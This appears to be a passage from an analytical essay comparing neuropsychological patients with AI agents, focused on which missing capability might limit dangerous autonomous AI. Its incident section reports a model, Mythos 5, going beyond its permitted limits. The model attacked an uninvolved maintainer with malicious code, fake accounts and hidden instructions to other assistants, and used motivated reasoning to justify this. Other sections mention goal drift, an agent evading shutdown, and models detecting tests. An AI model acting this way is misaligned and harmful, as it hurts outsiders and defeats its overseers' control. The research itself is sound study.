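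### Does an agent need a hippocampus?

Lasting memory is a stronger candidate for a missing part, because its absence follows from how companies use these models and not just from test scores. Park (2026) argues in *Position* that a memory system like the hippocampus is the cornerstone AI needs to reach human-level intelligence. Language models learn slowly, by correcting errors in their predictions over huge numbers of examples. Park compares this to implicit memory, which people build up gradually as habits and skills. People also have explicit memory for facts and events, so they can remember a wedding after attending it once. Park thinks AI needs a separate system for this kind of memory.

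He specifies what such a system would have to do. The memory receives a long list of numbers, E, that represents an event, and turns it into a code, S, in which nearly all the numbers are zero. It then strengthens the links among the few that are not. Later, when part of the event comes up again, it activates some of these numbers, the links activate the others, and the system reconstructs the whole event. To keep similar events apart, their codes must resemble each other less than the events do:

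similarity(S₁, S₂) < similarity(E₁, E₂).

The system must store similar events separately, so that Monday's breakfast and Tuesday's don't blur into one. It must also be able to store an event after a single exposure, and what it stores must not depend mainly on prediction errors.

Park overstates how much logical reasoning and executive functions depend on the hippocampus. H.M. did well at card sorting and K.C. at abstract reasoning, and the young people whom Vargha-Khadem and colleagues studied learned facts normally. Park himself cites that study as evidence that language can survive without episodic memory.

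His argument is stronger for long projects. He accepts that models can plan well when everything they need fits in the context window, but thinks they need episodic memory for work such as a year-long project divided into daily tasks. H.M.'s trouble with multi-step plans supports this.

The opposing view is that long context windows and stored notes will be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in an August 2025 interview quoted by Khoja and Hiscott that "models learn within the context" and that companies might train them to do it better. Herd had also thought that text-only memory might work well in practice. A text file already meets several of Park's requirements. It can store an event after one exposure, keep memories of two breakfasts separate, and find either from a few words. Its main weakness is that it contains only what the agent thought to write down.

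Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts take a lot of compute and become impractical when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. A model can write itself notes, which take less compute, but notes are a poor way to pass on a skill, just as reading about riding a bicycle probably won't teach someone to ride one. H.M. got better at mirror drawing with practice despite his amnesia. A model whose weights stay fixed does not improve this way, so calling it amnesic understates what it lacks.

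How much fixed weights limit an agent depends on the job. A model has already learned many common skills in training, and a company can train the next version on records of what the last one did, which nobody could do for H.M. Fixed weights will be a bigger handicap in a job that requires an unusual skill the model can learn only by doing that job.

### Learning on the job

Researchers are trying to let models keep learning after release. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small set of extra weights that keeps adjusting to experience. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a method in which a model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications and trains on what it has written. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. It got 47 percent right, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained on the passages alone. But as it learned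 more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones.

People with amnesia have the opposite problem, because they usually keep old knowledge but can hardly add to it.

Titans, a design Google researchers described at the end of 2024, has a memory module whose weights change while the model reads. Text that the model predicts badly changes the weights more, so surprising things are more likely to be remembered. By Park's definition this would not count as explicit memory, because prediction errors drive the learning. That definition seems too strict for judging what an agent can do. If a system can reliably recall an event after a single exposure, it hardly matters whether the memory formed because the event was surprising.

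Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving two copies of an agent the same month of work. One copy would only keep notes, and the other would also update its weights. If the second copy did no better on new tasks of the same kind, notes would be enough for that job.

### Drifting away from the goal

An agent with perfect notes can still stop pursuing its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents kept to an assigned goal when the environment pressured them to adopt a competing one, or when they first had to pursue a different goal as a step towards the main one. In the second case, an agent told to make money and then spend it on cutting pollution might just keep making money. Some runs were longer than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a novel.

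All the agents drifted to some degree, especially under pressure and over long runs. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed almost perfectly on course for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents became more likely to continue patterns in their earlier behaviour as the context grew. This resembles a frontal patient who keeps doing sums because the next sum is in front of her.

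Newer agents resist goal drift better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a stock-trading simulation where the goal was to maximise a hedge fund's profits. The models mostly kept to the goal, even under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often carried on in the same direction. This could cause trouble if a company uses a cheap model for the first part of a job and a better one for the rest.

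Drift of this kind isn't necessarily goal neglect. An agent that takes over someone else's work might reasonably treat the record as evidence of what the user now wants, as a new employee might copy what her predecessor did. These experiments measure drift by what an agent does. To show goal neglect in Duncan's sense, researchers would also have to ask the agent for its goal during the run and find that it stated the goal correctly while failing to act on it. Either way, drift would differ from H.M.'s failure on the way to Boston, since an agent can drift while its instructions are still in its context window.

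### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Herd's rough comparison of the context window with working memory has become less accurate as windows have grown. People can hold a few digits in mind, while a context window can hold several books. Hou and colleagues found that models correctly repeated nine digits in order 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people. But the models correctly repeated three digits backwards only 61 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people.

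If these were two groups of patients, the result would meet Shallice's requirement for a double dissociation. But that inference assumes that a task requires the same abilities of everyone who takes it. The digit task didn't, because the models could see the digits throughout and repeating them forwards was just copying. Hou and colleagues accept that their scores do not measure memory capacity. Their word-list test had the same problem, since people hear the list several times and recall as many words as they can, while the models had the list in view.

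A model can have the right information in its context window and still use the wrong part of the text. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested whether models could report the latest value of information that changed repeatedly. Accuracy fell towards zero as the number of outdated values grew, even though the text fitted easily into the context window. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and it also affects people, such as when someone gives an old phone number by mistake.

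A context window isn't episodic memory. An agent can keep a whole day's work in its context, whereas H.M. lost track of events when his attention moved on. But when the session ends, the agent loses everything in that context unless the scaffold saves some of it. What the agent forgets depends on engineers' decisions, which they can change.

Another difference is that few patients have studied the tests they take, while a language model may have read thousands of papers about them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to guard against this, as Hao and colleagues did with their alien planets. Park points out that companies collect examples of their models' failures and train on them. When a new model passes a test that an old one failed, it may have gained the missing ability or just more practice at the test.

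A harder problem is that current AI agents have no earlier, intact state. Caramazza's assumptions concern what an injury does to a healthy mind, but GPT-5 never had episodic memory to lose. When researchers say that it lacks something, they mean in comparison with people, and there is no reason to expect its abilities to divide into the same components as human ones.

Hou and colleagues tested this by sorting their 13 tests into the groups that psychologists use for people, such as working memory, cognitive control and episodic memory. If these groups fitted language models, a model's score on one test should be easier to predict from its scores on others in the same group. But the psychologists' groups gave no reliable advantage over random ones. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, found another sign that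 human labels can mislead. In the models they tested, planning scores were more closely related to results on exam-style questions than to results in interactive games, where planning ought to matter more.

Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. This doesn't show that models have only one ability. Richer countries tend to have both better roads and better hospitals, but a flood can destroy the roads and leave the hospitals standing. Neuropsychologists learned that memory and fluency are separable by studying people who had lost only one of them, which correlations among healthy people could not have shown.

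Researchers can deliberately delete an AI agent's notes, stop it from reasoning before it answers or hide its goal. They can then restore what they removed and test the same agent again, whereas H.M.'s surgery couldn't be reversed. These experiments can show which kinds of task suffer when each part is missing, even if the agent's parts don't match those of a brain.

Some comparisons with patients don't depend on assuming that models and brains have matching parts. Like E.V.R., a model may solve a problem it is given but fail to notice, halfway through a week of other work, that it needs to make a plan. As with C.W. and his diary, giving an agent a record of its past doesn't ensure that it will use the record well.

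## Which missing part would hold back a dangerous autonomous AI?

An AI agent that lacks something as basic as lasting memory may seem too limited to be dangerous. Dangerous autonomy here means an AI system's ability to pursue harmful courses of action over long periods without human help, such as breaking into one computer network after another for weeks. A forecaster who thinks that current agents fall short of this might argue as follows:

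1. Dangerous autonomy requires certain components.
2. Current systems have all of them except one.
3. Nothing else can do the work of the missing component.
4. So current systems are not dangerously autonomous, and will not be until someone supplies that component.

If the premises are true, the missing part is a gating component, meaning its absence alone keeps a system below a given level of dangerous autonomy.

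The cases of H.M., who could not live independently, and E.V.R., who could not manage his affairs, support the idea that agency requires several components. But running a life means dealing with new people, money and unexpected problems for decades, and a harmful project can be much narrower. H.M. could work on a crossword because the words he had filled in stayed on the page. A half-finished break-in also leaves a record, such as a list of the machines the intruder already controls. The abilities people need for ordinary life are therefore an imperfect guide to those a program needs for a cyberattack.

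It is hard to show that a system lacks only one component. E.V.R. passed almost every test his doctors gave him despite his frontal lobe damage, so passing many tests does not prove that nothing else is missing. Patients with one narrow loss are also unusual, and researchers often select them for that reason. If an agent lacks two necessary components, supplying one will not make it dangerous, so a forecaster who has noticed only one gap will expect danger too early.

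At least some patients have found a substitute for the part they are missing. Despite severe amnesia, J.C. used notes and timers to live alone and support himself. Few people with amnesia manage this, but a developer can give every copy of an AI agent the same note file.

### Four components and one weak one

Suppose a harmful project needs four components. The chance that each works well enough throughout the project is 0.95 for problem solving, 0.9 for planning, 0.6 for lasting memory and 0.9 for goal maintenance. These numbers are invented. If the project fails whenever any component fails, and the failures are independent, the chance of success is

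0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46.

Raising memory from 0.6 to 0.9 increases this to about 0.69. Making problem solving perfect increases it only to about 0.49, because problem solving was already the strongest component.

Memory is the best place for a developer to start, but it isn't necessarily a gate. If the other three components became perfect and memory stayed the same, the chance of success would be 0.6. Someone who considers a system dangerous once it succeeds half the time would call this one dangerous, even though its memory had not improved. With these numbers, better memory is necessary only for a chance of success above 0.6.

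An agent may also get more than one try. If each attempt has a 46 percent chance of success, three independent attempts give about an 84 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated tries matter for harms where one success is enough and failures go unnoticed, such as looking for a way into any one of a thousand companies. They matter less if the first failure alerts the defenders.

Without the assumption of independence, the same four reliabilities could give a chance of success anywhere from 0.35 to 0.6. It would be 0.35 if no two components failed on the same project, because their chances of failure would then add up to 0.65. It would be 0.6 if the other components failed only on projects where memory failed too, perhaps because the longest projects are hard for all of them. In that case, perfecting problem solving would leave the chance of success at 0.6.

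One component can also improve another. Seth Herd's *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* describes an agent that tries and fails to order a hairbrush online. If its executive functions can identify what went wrong, it can search its memory for the right kind of past experience. If the problem was the order form, it should look for past orders on similar websites, and if it couldn't find a hairbrush, it should look for other names for one. If raising memory to 0.9 also raised planning and goal maintenance from 0.9 to 0.95, the chance of success would be about 0.77 instead of 0.69.

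Outside aids cause a different error in the calculation. A note file that rescued three out of every four memory failures would raise the memory success rate from 0.6 to 0.9, and the agent would succeed 69 percent of the time even though its own memory hadn't changed. A forecaster who tested the model without its notes would still predict 46 percent.

### The case for each candidate

The four components differ in how much a long harmful project needs them, how easily something else can replace them, and how quickly they are improving.

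| Component | Need in a long harmful project | Substitutes | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | High, unless the work shows what the agent has done | Cheap for facts and events, poor for skills | Slow in models, faster in scaffolds |
| Goal maintenance | High, and greater in longer projects | Reminders are cheap but recover only part of the loss | Newer agents drift less |
| Planning | High, unless a person supplies the plan | Software can organise the search for a plan | Fast on well-defined problems |
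| Problem solving | High when the agent meets new obstacles | Known methods work only on familiar obstacles | Fast where answers are easy to check |

Park makes the most explicit case for lasting memory. He argues that long-term planning, symbolic reasoning and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) cannot come from gradual statistical learning alone and need a memory like the one the hippocampus provides. If he is right, a system without that memory would lack all three. He compares a language model working out 17 × 6 to someone using an abacus, who gets the right answer by following rules without understanding the numbers.

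The abacus comparison matters little for deciding whether a model is dangerous, though it may matter for deciding whether the model understands arithmetic. An agent that finds a password by following rules it doesn't understand still has the password. Park's dependence claim is also stronger than the patient evidence supports, since K.C. could reason about abstract problems. Long projects need lasting memory, but it is a poor candidate for the missing part that would hold back a dangerous AI, because it is the easiest of the four to replace at least partly.

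Herd put more weight on executive functions, including goal maintenance and planning. A system without them may repeat an action that doesn't work or drift into a side task, and a longer project gives it more chances to do so. In 2023 he thought bringing long-term goals back into the context window was an obvious remedy that nobody had yet tried. Developers now do this routinely, but it only partly prevents the problem.

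Herd argued that planning requires a system to recognise which decisions deserve careful thought. Someone about to cross a rickety bridge stops because she wants to reach the other side and can also see that she might fall. He attributed this pause to circuits in the basal ganglia that can hold back an action when both the possible reward and the risk are high. Newer models can stop to predict the results of a choice, but they may not do so at the right moments during a long job.

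Herd expected these missing parts to be easy to add, to strengthen one another and to speed up progress. However, he thought that adding them to the models of 2023 was unlikely by itself to produce systems that could threaten humanity's existence.

If Duncan is right that fluid intelligence contributes to every complex activity, we would expect poor problem solving to hold back a dangerous AI. François Chollet, who created a well-known set of abstract puzzles for AI systems, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns to do new things, and that skill at familiar tasks is a poor measure of it. An agent that could only repeat known solutions would get stuck when defenders did something unexpected. But many computer attacks use published methods against people who have not updated their software, so an agent could do considerable damage without solving a new problem.

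Judgement is another candidate, though it doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models on mathematics and programming by automatically checking their answers, but judgement is harder to train this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated in programming and mathematics, but warned that the same might not be true where answers are hard to check.

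Poor judgement made E.V.R.'s life much worse, so an AI system that chose its own projects might also need good judgement to succeed. A system working on a goal someone else chose would need less. Poor judgement can also make harm more likely, for instance if an agent takes a risk that a sensible person would avoid.

### The case against a single gate

A system can fail often without any one component being the main cause. If a project needs ten independent components and each works 90 percent of the time, the project succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Perfecting one component raises this only to about 39 percent. Smith and colleagues explained their patients' failures on realistic tasks in much the same way, since different patients failed for different reasons. A system like this would become dangerous through many small improvements, none of which would serve as a warning.

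Evidence from inside an AI company indirectly supports this view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because of AI, and had seen no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

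This assessment concerns the pace of research, so it doesn't show that current agents have every component they need, but it does suggest that a missing component may not stay missing for long. Outsiders also can't easily check the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. That limit would be outside the agent, so a comparison with brain damage would give no reason to look for it.

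### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve of the model's success against the time people take, and finds the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. This length reflects how difficult the tasks are for people, so a model with a one-hour horizon may take much more or less than an hour on a one-hour task.

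In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in roughly nine months.

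The trend is some evidence against a gate at these task lengths. If a missing component prevented agents from finishing anything longer than a working day, the horizon should have levelled off there, unless aids had compensated for it. But a component that matters only in projects lasting weeks could still become a gate. The tasks also may not require every component of dangerous autonomy. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, listed several ways in which METR's original tasks were easier than real work. A program could score every task, and the tasks involved no other agents and put few limits on resources.

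Long horizons are also hard to estimate. In January, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated that one new model had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too cautious. But the uncertainty range for METR's estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. November's figure is close to her original guess, although it comes from harder tasks.

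*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. It compares the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-implied lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. The exact ratios depend on how each company measures its own work, but gaps this large are a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job.

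### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, where a minute means what a person could do in that time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

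S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 54-hour task a quarter of the time, because it would have to get through two 27-hour stretches in a row without failing. The model also predicts that higher success rates require shorter tasks. For an 80 percent success rate, the task can last ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50 percent horizon, which is roughly nine hours for this agent. For 99 percent, it can last about 23 minutes.

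Which of these figures matters depends on the harm. An attacker who can fail many times without consequences may need only a 50 percent success rate. An agent hiding from developers who would shut it down after one obvious mistake needs a rate closer to 99 percent. Under Ord's model, at the current rate of doubling, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50 percent horizon.

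METR's 2025 data fitted the model fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicted an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes.

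If an agent's failure rate changes during a task, the change could hint at what is missing. If the rate rises, something may be building up, such as uncorrected errors, outdated text in the context window or the influence of a distraction, which would suggest a problem with memory or goal maintenance. If it falls, the agent may fail mostly at the start, by misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad plan.

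A constant failure rate doesn't show that an agent has all its components, though. H.M. lost track of what he was doing when something interrupted him, so if interruptions had come at random, his chance of failing would have been the same in every minute.

People's success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only about 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. This may be because they were better at correcting their mistakes. Ord pointed out that the results also combined people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

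### Can a horizon curve show that the rate changes?

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves Ord relied on cannot establish this, for a reason similar to the one he had raised about people.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a constant failure rate per hour in each group, with a horizon of ten hours for easy tasks and one hour for hard ones. It will complete about 41 percent of four-hour tasks and 29 percent of eight-hour tasks. If it had the same failure rate on every task and completed 41 percent of the four-hour ones, it would complete only 17 percent of the eight-hour ones. The rate seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy, but it stays the same within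 each task.

Zhao's solution is to run the same task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice on a four-hour task as once on an eight-hour task, because the total running time is the same. In this example, both chances are 29 percent. If the rate rises during a task, two short runs are safer than one long run of the same total length, so two successes on a four-hour task should be as likely as one success on a task shorter than eight hours.

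In METR's older data, the second pattern appeared for all five of the best models. For the typical one, succeeding twice on a task was about as likely as succeeding once on a task only 1.3 times as long. This is evidence against a falling failure rate, but it doesn't establish that the rate rises. In newer data, the result was no longer statistically clear when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues. A two-hour task might instead be more than twice as risky as a one-hour task because its ideas are harder, even if agents' performance doesn't deteriorate while they work. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

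### An incomplete agent attacks a stranger

An agent can try to harm someone without finishing a month-long project. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running a hacking exercise in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

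In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone uninvolved in the exercise. It made several fake accounts to pressure him into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The agent's memory aid may have contributed. Long-running agents often summarise their earlier work to free space in the context window, then use the summary as their record of that work. In this run, the summary misleadingly described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim".

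Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would have stopped if it had had better information. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed the misleading words and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet or asked it directly about the situation.

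With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it still pursued the attack in all 25 runs when it continued the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it pursued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Most of the other models in this experiment also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap.

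Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was part of the exercise. As evidence, it often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in his project, but many human programmers keep such files. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers catalogued all pointed towards the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training may have rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions that let them finish their tasks. They say they lacked the information about training needed to test this.

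### Is this like a patient who knows and doesn't act?

Mythos 5 gave the right answer but did not act on it, much like the frontal patient who drank water and then repeated the instruction not to. People with goal neglect can also explain a rule they are failing to follow. In all these cases, a correct answer is poor evidence that the information is controlling behaviour.

The comparison has limits. Asking the question may have led the model to think about something it would otherwise have ignored, as it may with people. In runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the issue may never have come up. Mythos 5 also argued that the rule did not apply, while people with goal neglect typically just carry on. Nobody has shown that the two failures have similar causes.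 Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, which has no obvious counterpart in a brain injury.

Their larger experiment used 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8 percent or less for the other six models. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles. In one run, it couldn't create an account on a software-sharing site because it failed a test meant to block bots. An obstacle like that can hold back an agent that has every component it needs, but only until the agent finds a way around it.

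Newer Claude models hardly ever attacked, but they also suspected more often that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so the model might have behaved differently on the real internet.

### Too little goal maintenance and too much

Poor goal maintenance can make an agent stop pursuing its task, but Mythos 5 kept working on the exercise after its legitimate methods had failed. It dropped the requirement to leave outsiders alone, which is a side constraint, or a limit on how an agent may pursue its main goal.

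Shallice and Burgess's patients show how these failures can occur together. A patient who keeps doing sums for 15 minutes maintains one goal too well and neglects the instruction to divide her time. Similarly, an agent may keep trying to get the data but lose track of the instruction to stay within the exercise. A single score for goal maintenance is therefore misleading, because it could rise while the agent got worse at staying within limits.

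An agent that forgets its main goal is unlikely to complete a long harmful project, though it may still cause accidents, while an agent that remembers the goal but drops the constraints can do harm even when the goal is innocent. If poor goal maintenance were what held back a dangerous AI, improving only its persistence would remove that barrier without making it any more likely to follow its constraints.

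Repeating the rule may not be enough, because the agent also has to accept that it applies. A reminder never to attack real people would not have stopped an agent that had already decided the maintainer was imaginary.

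## How can a capability test isolate one part?

Like the patients who passed ordinary clinical tests and then failed at shopping, an AI agent may do well on separate tests of memory, planning and problem solving but fail at a job that needs all three. This can happen because the tests never required it to decide for itself when to use each ability. But failure at the job doesn't show what the agent lacks, just as a missing brown loaf doesn't show why a patient failed to buy it.

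An isolating test is built so that failure points to a single component. An end-to-end test measures whether a system completes a whole realistic task, whatever abilities that requires. Goal maintenance is especially hard to isolate because it matters most when a person or agent has something else to do.

### Towers of blocks

One approach is to measure what a model can do, then check how much of that ability it uses in a larger task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

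goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (full-use return − random return).

The return is the score on a task, such as the height of a tower. The random return is the average score from acting at random. The full-use return is the best average score the model could get with the abilities it showed on separate tests. A ratio of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

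Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A tower of two randomly picked blocks averages 15 centimetres. Model A measures blocks well enough that it could average 16.8, and model B, which is worse at measuring, could average 16.2. Both actually average 16.1. A therefore achieves 1.1 of a possible 1.8 centimetres above random, a ratio of about 0.61. B achieves 1.1 of a possible 1.2, or about 0.92, so A leaves more of its ability unused even though their towers are equally tall on average.

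The numbers are invented, but Everitt and colleagues used this task with three, four and five blocks. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height, and models could measure as often as they liked. For an 8-centimetre block, the standard deviation is 0.8 centimetres for one reading and 0.4 centimetres for the average of four. A model that measures repeatedly can therefore distinguish blocks too similar in height to tell apart from single readings.

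To find the full-use return, the researchers first had each model estimate one block's height in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that measured as accurately as the model. The simulation added one of the recorded errors to each block's real height, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the true height of that tower. They repeated this 10,000 times.

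In a second task, models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The subtasks were to list the possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. In a third task, models also had to build the towers. There was a 20 percent chance that a random action would replace the one the model chose, and a 20 percent chance that a Wikipedia passage would appear as a distraction. The fourth task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

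Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. Most models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

The longer text of the larger task could have made the models worse at measuring. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long context. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the task themselves. The difference between the two conditions is similar to that between a desk test, where the examiner sets each step, and a shopping trip that the patient has to organise.

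### Why a model might not use an ability

The experiment is good evidence that these models could measure carefully and often didn't, but weaker evidence that they had lost track of the goal. Companies train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such training could conflict with measuring a block ten times. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of using its full ability.

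A model could also fail because it doesn't see how the subtasks fit together, which would be a planning problem. The logs make this unlikely, since the models nearly always understood that they should measure before building. But in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

The ratio also depends on the model trying hard in the separate tests. Model B's 0.92 could mean that it measures poorly even when it tries hard, or that it can measure well but was careless both times. When the full-use return is barely above the random return, a tiny change in the actual return also changes the ratio a lot.

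Models that scored high on one task tended to score high on the others, and were usually more persistent at rebuilding a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the ratio measures something fairly general, at least for stacking blocks. But the study has no results for models trained to reason before answering, because the ones the researchers tried in early 2025 often made up the environment's replies. The finding may not hold for the leading agents of late 2026.

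A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), compared an agent's moves across a grid with the best possible moves, then decoded information from the model's internal activity. The model had a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. When an agent heads the wrong way, its behaviour alone doesn't show why. This method could help researchers check whether the agent had the goal in the wrong place, or had it in the right place but failed to act on it.

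An easier check is to ask the agent what its goal is. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike and colleagues had agents state their goal at the end of each simulation, after up to 140,000 tokens. The answers generally matched what the agents had been doing. Some agents had first pursued a different goal as a step towards the main one. When these agents misstated the main goal, they nearly always gave a mixture of the two. This looks more like a change in the goal itself than like goal neglect.

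### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of isolating tests. Its framework, from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties that people use. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

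One proposal is to test each faculty with several tasks in different formats, so that a quirk of one format doesn't determine the score. The questions should be private to keep them out of training data, and an independent group should check the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI system. The system's profile would show what percentage of these people it outperformed on each faculty.

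The paper presents profiles only for imaginary systems, because many of the tests did not exist. The March 2026 announcement *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps. One of the five was executive functions, which include goal maintenance in this framework.

The framework places prospective memory under memory, but a person can lose track of intentions without having a poor memory, as Shallice and Burgess's patients did. If an agent failed a test of prospective memory, its memory score would fall, and developers might give it a larger store of notes instead of the reminder it needed.

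Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including any built-in tools, because a model tested alone may behave quite differently from the product people use. They accept that this makes the results harder to interpret. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. The human volunteers should at least have the same tools.

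They also say that component tests cannot replace end-to-end tests of the work a system will do, and that researchers still have to establish how each faculty affects real-world performance. They expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations, but E.V.R.'s case shows why their caution is important. He was above average on most of what his doctors measured and could not keep a job.

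### Supplying everything except one ability

A researcher can also isolate an ability by removing the need for the others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this for execution, the ability to carry out a plan correctly. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge, and each named word determined its next step.

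All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 steps without a mistake. Such mistakes could explain why models failed at long Tower of Hanoi puzzles even when given a written procedure.

A short test can hide a large difference in execution. On Ord's assumption of a constant chance of failure, if a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

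H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

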